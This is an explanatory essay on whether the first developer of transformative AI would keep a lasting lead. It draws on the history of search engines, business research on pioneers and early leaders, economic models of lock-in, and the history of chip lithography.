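# First-mover advantage in transformative AI and the precedent of search engines

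## What is a first-mover advantage, and why compare AI with search engines?

A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from being earlier than rivals. It may fade within months or last for decades. Business scholars use the term mostly for companies that enter a new market before anyone else, and they look for the gain in profits, market share or survival. The same idea appears in forecasts about artificial intelligence. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people expect that the first company or state to control it will have a lasting advantage. Others expect rivals to catch up, as they have in most industries.

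Both camps can cite general web search as a precedent. A general search engine answers queries on any subject from an index of the whole web. Google has held about 90 percent of that market for years against well-funded rivals, so a lead in software can evidently last. But Google was not the first search engine, so it is hard to attribute its position to being first.

### The argument in 2010

People who debated machine intelligence were already arguing over this comparison in 2010, before there was a chatbot market to study. One side took search engines and Microsoft's Windows as the model. Neither Google nor Windows was the first product of its type, so they concluded that being first helps a company but doesn't guarantee that it will win. They argued that because AI is software, the right reference class, or set of past cases on which to base a forecast, is the record of other software.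 Eurisco, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, were early examples of machine intelligence, and neither gave its makers control of the field. On this view, the first to build machine intelligence would get roughly what early movers in information technology tend to get, which is a large but not necessarily decisive advantage.

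Their opponents thought search engines were the wrong reference class. Engineers improve a search engine, but an AI able to improve itself would take over that work, and nothing in web search or desktop operating systems resembles this. They argued that predicting such an AI's effects from Google's history was like assuming a car made of radioactive metal and plastic explosive couldn't destroy a city because the Model T Ford had dominated its era without doing so.

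The car comparison shows that two things can share a name and behave differently, but not whether AI contains anything like the explosive, which is what the two sides disagreed about. The appeal to a reference class isn't much stronger, because calling AI "software" doesn't identify which features of earlier software made a lead last or fail.

People also disagreed about how AI self-improvement would arrive. Those who favored the search comparison expected programming to be automated gradually, as it already had been with compilers, code generators and automated tests, with people still reviewing code for a long time. Several developers would then have powerful tools before any of them could remove humans from the work. Supporters of the comparison also pointed out that faster innovation helps rivals, because although the leader may be vulnerable for less time, rivals can make more attempts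 to catch up each month.

If tools that speed up research reach every developer at about the same time, followers can progress as fast as the leader, even while they remain behind. If the leader keeps the tools to itself, each improvement brings the next one sooner for the leader alone, and the gap can widen.

### First movers, early leaders and incumbents

A first mover, or pioneer, is the first firm or state to sell a product or hold a technology. The first café in a new neighborhood is a first mover there, even if it closes within the year. An early leader is the actor that dominates during a technology's early growth, whether or not it was first. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Procter & Gamble's Pampers, for example, was not the first disposable diaper, but it grew so much bigger than the pioneers that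 people forgot them.

An incumbent is a company already established in a market when a newcomer arrives, as Procter & Gamble is for anyone who starts a diaper company today. A barrier to entry is anything that makes it expensive or slow for the newcomer to enter the market, and that the incumbent never faced or no longer faces. Supermarket shelf space can be a barrier, because the new company has to persuade shops to remove a brand that already sells, while the incumbent has its space.

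Whether a firm counts as a pioneer or a later entrant depends on how broadly one defines the market. In 1993 the marketing scholars Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used old books and periodicals to identify the pioneers in 36 product categories. For copiers, they named 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer and treated Xerox as a later entrant. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, whose work has shaped research on first movers, questioned this in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998). They pointed out that Thermofax machines needed coated paper, so one could equally call Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copiers.

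The first mover can also differ from country to country. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of premium gin, where Beefeater was the pioneer in the United States and Gordon's in Britain. They advise asking "first in what?" before anything else, because developing a technology, putting a product on sale and building a market are separate achievements. In AI, the laboratory that first trains a model with a new skill may not be the first to sell it, and a later company may bring that skill to most users.

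### Where an advantage comes from

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools taught, and consultants repeated, that companies should get to market first. In the summer of 1986, Lieberman and Montgomery, both at Stanford, began arguing about the idea over lunch and found that they meant different things by it. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) tried to bring order to the subject by naming three possible sources of advantage. *Entry Timing Advantages*, a later survey of the field, describes this as the most widely accepted classification.

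One source of first-mover advantage is technological leadership. A pioneer may win a patent race, or it may move down the learning curve, cutting its costs and improving its methods as it gains experience. Samsung's memory-chip business, for example, earned high profits at the start of each chip generation, when it had most of the market and little price competition, and reinvested them to be first into the next generation as well.

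An early company can also gain an advantage by taking control of scarce assets, such as the best sites or raw materials, before rivals arrive. For example, a gas station owner might buy the only plot beside a highway exit. But Lieberman himself later judged, in the 2010 encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, that taking resources early seldom gives a company much in practice. Skilled staff are especially hard to keep because they can leave for a rival.

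The remaining source in the 1988 scheme is switching costs, which are the money, time or effort a user loses by changing supplier. A traveler with a large balance of frequent-flyer miles has a reason to stay with one airline even when another is cheaper. An office that has trained its staff on one company's software faces a larger switching cost, because it would have to retrain them. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which arise when a product, such as the telephone, becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

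The 1988 paper also listed the disadvantages of moving first. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, and they can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A technological shift can open a new way into the market, and the pioneer may be too inflexible to respond. Digital Equipment Corporation suffered from such a shift. It pioneered the minicomputer and did very well, but failed when personal computers arrived.

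Ten years later, Lieberman and Montgomery reviewed the research that had followed and became more cautious. Order of entry did have effects, especially on market share, but these faded with time and varied widely between products and countries. The effects were larger when the pioneer had the market to itself for longer. They were also weaker than the effects of price and advertising, so a late entrant with enough money and skill could overtake a pioneer. Lieberman and Montgomery suspected that the advantages of following might matter as much as the advantages of leading, and concluded that no simple advice about when to enter a market would hold. They repeated their earlier worry that the concept was "too general and definitionally elusive to be useful" as a focus for empirical research.

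One of their doubts, which applies directly to AI, is that a company may enter a market early because it is already good, so its later success may not come from being early. Economists call this problem endogeneity, and it makes the effect of timing hard to separate from the effects of talent and resources. An AI laboratory that reaches a milestone first probably also has a lot of computing power and many strong researchers. If it is still ahead three years later, those may be the reason, and the head start may have added very little.

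By 2012, Lieberman and Montgomery were warning readers to distrust any claim of first-mover advantage that lacked a plausible mechanism. They had in mind the dot-com boom, when companies and investors raced to be first online without asking what would keep them ahead. In 2026, UCLA Anderson Review reported Lieberman's view that being first is better "in some circumstances." That is a thin conclusion after four decades, and Lieberman finds it unsatisfying too. Still, it implies that anyone who claims the first developer of transformative AI will keep its lead should explain what would stop others from catching up.

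### Capability, market position and influence

Anyone who argues that AI has a first-mover advantage also needs to specify what the first developer would keep. A lead in capability means being able to do something that rivals can't yet do, and is naturally measured by the lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A lead in a market means having the customers. Influence over others means being able to shape what other people, firms or states do, including those who never buy anything from the leader. Arguments about AI can shift from one of these to another unnoticed, but none of them guarantees the next.

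Microsoft built its early position in personal computers on DOS, an operating system it bought from the small Seattle company that created it. Microsoft ended up with the market even though the Seattle programmers had the capability first.

A company can also keep its market position after losing the technical lead that produced it. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators had duplicated 60 percent of the patented innovations in one set of studies within four years, typically for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent. A successful copy ends the pioneer's technical lead, but customers may stay with the original supplier because of habits, contracts or trained staff.

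A large market share also doesn't bring much influence outside the market. Procter & Gamble's diaper sales presumably give it some influence over supermarkets and suppliers, but no government changes its foreign policy because of them. Influence can exist without a market. A state whose codebreakers could read every other state's messages would have a strong advantage in any negotiation without having any customers or revenue.

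Likewise, an AI laboratory might build the strongest model in the world and keep it for internal use, with no effect on its market share. Or a company might have most of the customers while several rivals offer equally good models. Either could still be very far from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. So even if a company has kept its customers for twenty years, that doesn't show whether it would gain power over people who aren't its customers.

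### What the search precedent covers

The history of search engines is evidence about market position. Google entered late, took the lead and kept it, so we can examine fairly closely what keeps users with an established leader and whether money and engineering talent are enough to displace it. If the features that protect Google also exist in AI markets, we have reason to expect an early leader in AI to keep its customers. Otherwise, the precedent is much weaker evidence, even about ordinary commercial competition.

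Search is still one case, and people bring it up because the lead lasted. It can therefore show that a lead in software can last for many years, but not how often this happens. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon found a similar problem in 1997 when they compared 90 published tests of first-mover advantage. The choice of industry affected whether a study reported an advantage.

The analogy with search engines would not necessarily be exact even if Google were the first to build machine intelligence, although some people in 2010 thought it would be. The product and the reasons for staying ahead might be different. Digital Equipment's strength in minicomputers, for example, did not carry over to personal computers.

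The larger gap in the comparison concerns products that speed up their own improvement. Search engines improve through a data feedback loop, in which more users yield more data, the data improve the results, and better results attract more users. The loop depends on people typing queries and clicking on links, so a search engine that loses its users also loses the data. With an AI that does AI research, each better model would help to build the next one inside the laboratory. The developer might need no customers for this to continue, provided it could pay for the computing power. Google's record with search contains no example of such a process, so we can't tell from it whether the process would put the developer further and further ahead of competitors, slow down as the easy improvements ran out, or spread to other laboratories before it made much difference.

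## Which mechanisms turn an early lead into a lasting one?

Economists have modeled at least six ways in which an early lead can make it easier to stay ahead. Each works only under certain conditions.

### Learning by doing

On a learning curve, a firm's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units it has made doubles. On an "80 percent curve," each doubling cuts unit cost to 80 percent of its previous level. Unit cost is then a × Q^(−0.32), where Q is the total number of units made and a is the cost of the first. A leader that has made four times as much as its follower is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the follower's. The leader can set a price at which the follower loses money, win more orders and move further down the curve.

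The best-studied example is memory chips. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of these chips from 1974 to 1992 and found learning rates of about 20 percent. Most of the cost saving comes from yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a chip's production, a factory may discard as much as 90 percent of its output, and later less than 10 percent.

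Followers also learn from the leader, which reduces the leader's cost advantage. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival's making one. If the same ratio applies here, a leader that has made 400 units and a follower that has made 100 have the equivalent of 433 and 233 units of experience. The leader's unit cost is then 82 percent of the follower's, rather than 64 percent.

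The cost gap also narrows if the leader stops outselling the follower, even with no spillover between them. If each firm makes another 400 units, their totals rise to 800 and 500, and the leader's unit cost is 86 percent of the follower's.

Experience with one product may not help with the next. In five of the seven chip generations, Irwin and Klenow found no significant benefit from experience with earlier ones. A memory-chip leader therefore had to earn most of its cost advantage again every few years, although the profits from one generation could pay for an early start on the next, as Samsung's did. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) estimated a similar learning rate, around 22 percent, from data for 2004 to 2019, but found that experience did carry over between technologies within the same factory. Both findings may be right,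 because the studies cover different periods and kinds of chipmaker.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that a lot of learning crosses borders. They suspect it spreads through customers who order from several manufacturers, through equipment suppliers, and through engineers who change jobs. But companies can cut off much of this. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think restricted access helps explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier.

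Firms can also lose know-how, for example when experienced staff leave. Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues showed in *Learning-by-doing, organizational forgetting, and industry dynamics* that forgetting, besides cancelling some of the learning, can combine with it to make firms cut prices aggressively. This makes sense because a firm that might lose know-how has to keep selling just to keep its costs from rising.

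### Learning from user data

The data feedback loop resembles learning by doing, except that experience makes the product better instead of cheaper to make. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) modeled an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price for the same customers in each period. A customer gets the product's stand-alone value plus an amount that grows with the data the firm has collected. Either firm may sell at a loss to win customers now, because their data improves the product it can sell later.

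The entrant wins if its stand-alone product is better than the incumbent's by at least the threshold Δ = (1 − δ) × (g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …). The gap in data-based value is g₀ now, g₁ one period from now, and so on, with each firm's future calculated as if that firm won every customer from today. The weight of the next period relative to this one is δ, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that data can add at most 10 points of value, that the incumbent already has all 10, that the entrant has none, and that δ is 0.9. If the entrant catches up in two periods, gaining five points in each, the gap is 10 points now, 5 next period and zero after that. The threshold is then 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 5), or 1.45 points. If catching up takes ten periods, at one point a period, the threshold rises to 4.1 points. The data add the same 10 points in both cases, but slower learning protects the incumbent more. The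 threshold is almost three times as high because the entrant spends longer behind.

Both thresholds are well below 10 because the entrant can subsidize its customers while it learns. Hagiu and Wright point out that this changes when the product has to be free. If the entrant can't pay people to use it, users compare the two products as they are today, and the entrant needs the full 10-point advantage. Search engines are free to users, so a data lead could be harder to overcome in search than in a market where customers pay.

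Statistics gives a general reason to expect diminishing returns to data. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a firm with four times the data has half the error. Users will probably notice the difference between errors of 10 percent and 5 percent, but hardly anyone will notice the difference between 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. *Is knowledge power?* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) gives the example of the smart thermostat, which learns a household's habits quickly. Nest, the first producer, now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell.

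Extra data can stay valuable for much longer where rare cases matter. A driver-assistance system may reach 90 percent accuracy after a moderate number of test miles and need far more to reach 99.99 percent, but a system that fails one time in ten isn't much use in a car. Most of the economic value may come from the last fraction of a percent. Hagiu and Wright therefore advise measuring how much extra data add for users, because gains in accuracy can greatly understate the data's value.

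It also matters whether a product learns across users or about each user separately. A traffic app learns across users, because each driver's movements improve the forecast for everyone, while a thermostat mostly learns about one household. In the model, the same threshold determines who wins in both cases, but the winner earns more when learning is across users. Learning about one user makes it harder for that user to leave, and customers who foresee this will demand a lower price at the start. This kind of learning also gives the firm no advantage with people who have never used the product. Hagiu and Wright think a firm is best protected when it learns in both ways.

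A rival may not need the leader's data. Speech-recognition software such as Dragon once needed training on each user's voice, and became more accurate as that person used it. Then researchers built systems that worked for almost any speaker after training on existing databases, and many companies could offer the service. Rivals can also copy improvements that anyone can see in the product, and old data may stop being relevant. An entrant with less data but a better algorithm may also gain more from each new customer, which lets it bid more for them.

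### Switching costs, defaults and untested products

A leader can also keep customers without a better or cheaper product if switching is enough trouble. The economist Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory of switching costs in the 1980s. Suppose two firms can supply the same software for $50 a year, and switching takes effort that a customer would pay $30 to avoid. If the rival charges $50, the incumbent can charge up to $80 before a customer who looks one year ahead gains by leaving.

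But the high price also makes it easier for rivals to enter the market. If the incumbent has 90 customers and must charge everyone the same, it makes a profit of $2,700 at a price of $80. Cutting the price to $50 to win ten new buyers would leave it with no profit, so it is better off letting a rival have them. If a tenth of customers leave the market each year and new people replace them, fewer than half of the original customers remain after seven years. An incumbent can keep rivals from winning new buyers this way by offering discounts only to new customers, as many phone companies do.

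A default is the option a user gets without choosing, such as a phone's preset search engine. Changing it may take only a few taps, but people have to notice that they can and think it worth doing. A company can buy the default position from whoever controls it, so a rich latecomer can take it over unless the incumbent earns more from each user and can bid higher.

Buyers may also stay with a pioneer because they know its product works. *Product differentiation advantages of pioneering brands* (Schmalensee, 1982) analyzes goods whose quality people can judge only by using them. In a simplified version, a dose of medicine is worth $10 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer knows from experience that the pioneer's brand works and pays $6 for it, for a net gain of $4. A later brand is just as good, but the buyer sees only an 80 percent chance that it works, so a dose has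 an expected value of $8. To match the pioneer's offer, the later brand can charge at most $4, a third less than the pioneer. When the pioneer entered, buyers had no other medicine, so with the same 80 percent odds it could have charged up to $8.

The later firm needs what Carpenter and Nakamoto call "something extra," such as a bargain price, and the expense may discourage it from entering. But free samples, guarantees and trustworthy reviews can remove buyers' doubt about a first purchase. That doubt also doesn't protect the pioneer from losing customers who tried its product and found that it didn't work for them.

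### Network effects and path dependence

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that network effects can leave a market's outcome to chance. In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B.

Suppose people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person gets 10 points of extra value from the technology they prefer, plus 2 points for every person already using the one they choose. At first everyone follows their own taste. Once A is six users ahead, its lead is worth 12 points, more than the 10 that someone who prefers B would give up, so everyone who arrives after that chooses A. The same happens with B if it gets six ahead first. If each newcomer is equally likely to prefer either technology, one of them reaches that lead after 36 users on average. One technology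 is certain to take over eventually, but nobody can tell beforehand which. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of early events.

The winner may even be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains 1 point for every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A because it is worth more, and so does everyone after them, so B never gets any users. Yet if the two had the same number of users, B would be worth more than A once that number passed 30.

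The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis agreed that this could happen but argued that it is rare, because if B would be better for nearly everyone, somebody can make money by arranging the move. B's owner could sell below cost to the first 30 users and earn the money back from later ones. Arthur's simplest examples leave this out because nobody in them owns either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis also reexamined the most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard. They found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster, and noted that August Dvorak, who held its patent, may have been involved in the best-known test in its favor.

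Their objection is strong against the claim that markets often get stuck with the wrong product, but much weaker against the claim that leads last, because a market can stay with one supplier for decades when that supplier's product is the best available.

Whether a better newcomer can break in depends partly on what users expect of each other. In a version of Hagiu and Wright's model where a product improves while people are using it, the firm that creates more value wins if customers expect everyone to choose whatever is best for the group. If they expect everyone to stay with the incumbent, the incumbent wins too often. Even so, in *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright consider network effects from data to be usually weaker than ordinary ones, and less likely to lock users in.

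Compatibility can remove the advantage a company gets from network effects. People who switch email providers can still write to everyone who uses the old one, so the network effect benefits email as a whole rather than any one provider. The advantage also weakens when people can easily use two products at once, as many do with messaging apps.

### Rising spending on quality

A bigger market usually has room for more firms. In a standard model of competition, each of N equal firms earns S/N² before the cost of entry, where S is customers' total spending. If entry costs each firm F, firms keep entering until N reaches the square root of S/F. With an entry cost of 1, a market of 100 supports ten firms and a market of 400 supports twenty.

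In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why some industries don't follow this pattern. Companies in these industries attract customers by spending fixed sums on research or advertising, and a larger market makes it worthwhile to spend more. A new feature that earns an extra dollar per customer justifies spending up to $1 million on it when there are a million customers, and up to $10 million when there are ten million. As the market grows, the leading firms raise their spending and a newcomer has to match it. The extra revenue therefore goes into higher spending by the same few companies. Sutton called these costs endogenous sunk costs, "sunk" because firms can't get the money back and "endogenous" because their rivalry determines how much they spend.

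Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries such as salt and sugar, where advertising hardly mattered, concentration could be much lower in larger markets. In heavily advertised industries such as breakfast cereal, a few firms kept large shares even in the biggest countries.

The mechanism works only if better quality comes mainly from fixed spending and buyers largely agree on what is better. A restaurant, by contrast, must buy good ingredients for every meal, and diners disagree about food, so a large city has thousands of restaurants.

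Sutton's argument predicts how many large firms a market will have, but not which ones. Three companies could dominate an industry for fifty years and take turns at the top. A particular leader stays on top only if its past spending still helps it, for instance through a brand that customers remember. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2016) reviewed research on how long brand shares persist in consumer goods and on the strategic advantages of established brands. A new entrant can also bring money from another industry or find a much cheaper way to reach the same quality.

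In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend toward monopoly, partly because of fixed costs. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj put more weight on control of complementary assets such as computing power.

### Pre-emption and the reluctance to replace oneself

A monopolist often has more to lose from competition than a newcomer has to gain. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 alone, but each firm would earn 40 if a newcomer entered. Their combined earnings would be only 80 because competition lowers prices. The monopolist would pay up to 60 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay at most 40 to get in.

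In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery used this reasoning to argue that a monopolist has an incentive to patent new technologies before anyone else can, even ones it never intends to use. It could win the patent even if it were worse at research, as long as its extra research costs didn't exceed its advantage in the bidding.

The argument depends on the numbers. If the newcomer could use the invention to reach customers the incumbent can't serve, and so earn 70, the incumbent's 60 would no longer be enough. If there are three separate ways to make a rival product, blocking all of them could cost the incumbent about 120, twice what protecting its monopoly is worth.

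Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on the unstated assumption that the winner can't sell the patent. If the winner can sell it, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. With the numbers above, the entrant would then earn more by selling the patent to the incumbent, at any price between 40 and 60, than by competing. The monopoly would still survive, but through a purchase that a competition authority might forbid.

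In a reply first published in 1983, Jennifer Reinganum challenged the assumption that the firm that spends most is certain to invent first. In Reinganum's model, spending more only makes an early discovery more likely, and the incumbent keeps earning profits from its old product until some firm succeeds. An innovation is drastic if it is so much better or cheaper that its owner takes the whole market. If the old product earns 100 a year and a drastic innovation would earn 150, getting the innovation a year sooner is worth 150 to the challenger but only 50 to the incumbent, which loses the old profits.

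The incumbent still invests because it wants to avoid losing the race, but it invests less than the challenger. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, concluded that the incumbent would patent such an innovation "less often than not," and that persistent monopoly was much less worrying than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis implied. When an innovation is smaller and the old product would keep some of its market, the incumbent has more reason to pre-empt the challenger.

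The same disagreement extends to how much a small research lead is worth. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts two groups of earlier models. In one, progress is certain, and even a tiny lead makes the follower give up, because it knows the leader can match any effort and still finish first. The leader can then act like a monopolist. In the other group, a firm's past research doesn't affect its chance of a discovery today, so no firm can pre-empt the others, and all of them compete hard until one succeeds. Real research presumably falls in between, since laboratories build on earlier work but also get lucky.

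### Conditions for a lasting lead

These mechanisms can reinforce one another, but they protect different kinds of lead. Learning by doing and learning from data can preserve an advantage in capability, while switching costs and network effects preserve one in the market.

| Mechanism | Condition for lasting | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Know-how stays inside the firm, and the leader keeps outselling its rivals | Spillovers to followers, loss of experienced staff, a product generation that needs new know-how |
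| Learning from user data | Extra data keep adding value for users, and rivals have no good substitute | Diminishing returns, other sources of data, copying, better algorithms |
| Switching costs, defaults and untested products | Leaving is costly, or buyers doubt newer products | New customers, free trials, easier transfer, a higher bid for the default |
| Network effects | Users want to be where others are and expect them to stay | Compatibility, use of several products at once, subsidies that move many users together |
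| Endogenous sunk costs | Fixed spending buys quality that most buyers want, and past spending still helps the leader | A cheaper route to the same quality, buyers who stop caring about improvements, a rich entrant |
| Pre-emption | Competition would destroy a lot of profit, and the incumbent can block every route in | Many routes to entry, or a drastic innovation that is uncertain and would replace the incumbent's own product |

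## How often do pioneers keep their markets?

In the 1980s the statistics seemed to favor pioneers strongly. Most of the evidence came from PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of 29 percent. In one study of consumer goods, early followers had 17 percent and late entrants 12. In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* reported that, of 25 brands that had led their categories in 1923, 19 still led them.

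*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) identified two faults in the database behind this evidence. The database contained only businesses that still existed. It also relied on someone at each business to say whether the business had been "one of the pioneers," and 52 percent said yes.

Suppose, for example, that ten towns each got their first pizzeria in 1990. Five of those pizzerias have closed, and the other five each sell 20 percent of their town's pizza. If the closed ones count as zero, the average share of a first pizzeria is 10 percent. A researcher who visits only the ones still open will get 20 percent, double the true figure, because of survivor bias, the error of leaving out the failures. Now suppose that in each of the five towns where the first pizzeria closed, the biggest one today sells 40 percent and its owner sincerely believes it was first. A researcher who takes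 the owners' word will find ten "pioneers" with an average share of 30 percent, triple the true figure.

### What the old records show

Golder and Tellis avoided both errors by reading books and periodicals from the time when each market was new. The method turned up some forgotten companies. In the 1960s, for example, *Financial World* praised Howard Johnson's, a pioneer of restaurant franchising that ran the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants.

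They looked at 50 product categories, but 14 were so old that nobody could identify the first seller, so their rates rest on 36. Of these, 17 were fairly recent consumer products, 12 came from the *Advertising Age* list, and 7 had a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. The choice of categories therefore favored pioneers, if anything. The results did not:

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
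|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |
| Average entry date | First | 13 years after the pioneer |

Pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19 percent. The companies that led at the time of the study had entered an average of 20 years after the pioneer, or 11 years in categories that began after the Second World War. In those newer categories, the typical pioneer led for only five years. Pioneers of durable goods, such as dishwashers and video recorders, failed more than twice as often as pioneers of goods that people buy repeatedly. Golder and Tellis attributed this difference to faster technological change.

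These numbers are evidence against the old claim that pioneers usually win, but they don't show that a company improves its odds by waiting. An early leader, by definition, had the largest share while the market was growing fast, so it had already beaten its rivals once. Other companies presumably entered just as late and failed without ever leading. Because the table leaves them out, survivor bias now favors the early leaders instead of the pioneers.

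The study covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, or ten per category. If the leader of each market were chosen at random, a pioneer would lead about 10 percent of the time, so 11 percent is not clearly a poor result. This suggests that being first probably made little difference to who led decades later.

"Failure" here also means only that the company stopped selling in the category under its original brand name. A critic named Rooney told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that the 47 percent failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. Golder and Tellis acknowledged that they had measured market share, and that a pioneer might earn good money before losing its market.

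A head start seems to help brands that survive. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* covers 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods, in which pioneers kept a larger market share advantage the longer they had been alone in the market. Second entrants needed more than two decades to eliminate that advantage. However, Franco et al. (2009) found that pioneers with weak technological capabilities had lower survival rates than firms that responded later or skipped a new product generation. They also noted that 839 peer-reviewed publications had neither proved nor refuted that first-mover advantage exists.

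### The pace of technology and the pace of the market

The results may be mixed partly because the studies average over very different markets. In *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2005), Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla proposed sorting markets by how fast the technology improves and how fast customers adopt the product.

| Technology | Market growth | Example | Prospect for the first mover |
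|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Vacuum cleaners | Little early profit, but a lasting lead is very likely |
| Slow | Fast | Personal stereos | Early gains are very likely, and a lasting lead is likely if the firm can afford to keep up with demand |
| Fast | Slow | Digital cameras | Early gains are very unlikely, and a lasting lead is unlikely |
| Fast | Fast | Personal computers | Early gains are likely, but a lasting lead is very unlikely |

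Slow technical progress gives rivals few chances to offer something better, and slow market growth gives the pioneer time to reach most customers itself. The least attractive market to enter first is one where technology improves quickly but demand grows slowly. According to an article on the business site Zawya, the pioneer in such a market faces years of flat sales and losses while new competitors arrive with improvements, and only a company with a great deal of money can survive.

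AI chatbots improved and spread quickly at the same time, so they would presumably belong in the last row. But the scheme is easier to apply in hindsight, because a company can't be sure how fast a market will grow, and its own spending may affect that growth. Golder and Tellis thought that in many categories, rapid growth began because the early leader invested heavily in building the market. The examples also depend on which company counts as first. Suarez and Lanzolla used Sony's Walkman of 1979 as an example of a successful first mover in personal stereos, whereas Golder and Tellis named Panasonic, which entered in 1970, as the pioneer.

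Averages and categories are also of little use for explaining how a particular leader keeps rivals out, or why it eventually fails to. Chip lithography and PC operating systems are two sectors that have been exceptionally hard to enter.

### Chip lithography

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. In the industry's first decades, almost every new type of machine brought a new leader. Kulicke and Soffa introduced the first commercially successful machine in 1965 and held nearly all of a very small market for nine years. Cobilt and Kasper then replaced it, and Perkin-Elmer later replaced them. Established firms usually invested heavily in the next design, but they tended to treat it as a variation on the machine they already knew how to build.

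The American company GCA released the first stepper, the DSW 4800, in 1978, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. A stepper shrinks a circuit pattern to a quarter or a fifth of its size and prints it on one small area of the wafer at a time, moving the wafer between exposures. This allowed finer detail, and steppers became the industry's main machines in the 1980s.

GCA soon lost its lead to Nikon. *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (Pieczulewski, 1995) attributes this largely to how the two companies treated their customers. By 1980 Japanese chipmakers found GCA's stepper slow, unreliable and hard to operate. A former GCA executive recalled that the company knew about the complaints but believed a machine good enough for American chipmakers should be good enough for Japanese ones.

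Nikon took a GCA stepper apart to learn how it worked. Its first prototype was poor, but chipmakers installed it next to GCA's machine in a factory and spent three or four years helping Nikon improve it. Nikon also made its own lenses, a stepper's central component, while GCA had to buy them. By 1984 Nikon had 60 percent of the Japanese stepper market and GCA had 30. GCA had more experience with steppers, but Nikon learned from both GCA's product and its customers.

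Nikon and its compatriot Canon also had help that most late entrants lack. In the late 1970s a research project run by five Japanese chipmakers, with the government paying about half the cost, ordered prototypes from both companies. The payment to Canon covered only a fifth to a quarter of what it spent on development. Pieczulewski thinks the detailed specifications mattered more than the money, because each company learned from them what five large customers would want to buy. Between 1982 and 1989, Nikon's share of world lithography sales rose from 13.5 to 37.9 percent and Canon's from 15.8 to 24.1 percent, while the American companies' combined share fell from 62 to 21 percent.

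ASML, the Dutch company that now leads the industry, entered the market even later. It began as a project inside the electronics company Philips, which spun it out in 1984, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*. GCA had been selling steppers for six years by then. ASML had 8.8 percent of the market in 1989, and Nikon and Canon still had 70 to 80 percent between them around 1995, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography*.

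ASML is now the only company that sells machines for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer circuits with light of a much shorter wavelength. But the technique came from researchers in Japan and the United States in the 1980s (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early results in 1986, the audience doubted that anyone could have made an image by bending X-rays. American national laboratories did much of the later research, and Intel provided a large part of the money. ASML started its program in 1997 and joined the American effort in 1999, while Japan ran its own programs (ASML, *Making EUV*). ASML shipped a prototype in 2010, but electronic devices with chips made this way didn't go on sale until 2019.

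A rival to ASML would first have to reproduce its light source. Lasers in ASML's machine hit 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and each droplet gives off a flash of extreme-ultraviolet light. For years the available sources produced only a few watts. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, the Californian company Cymer passed 10 watts in 2013, still far too little for production, and ASML bought it that year to speed up the work.

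Air and glass both absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use extraordinarily smooth mirrors instead of lenses. ASML and the German company Zeiss had spent 20 years on these optics by 2013.

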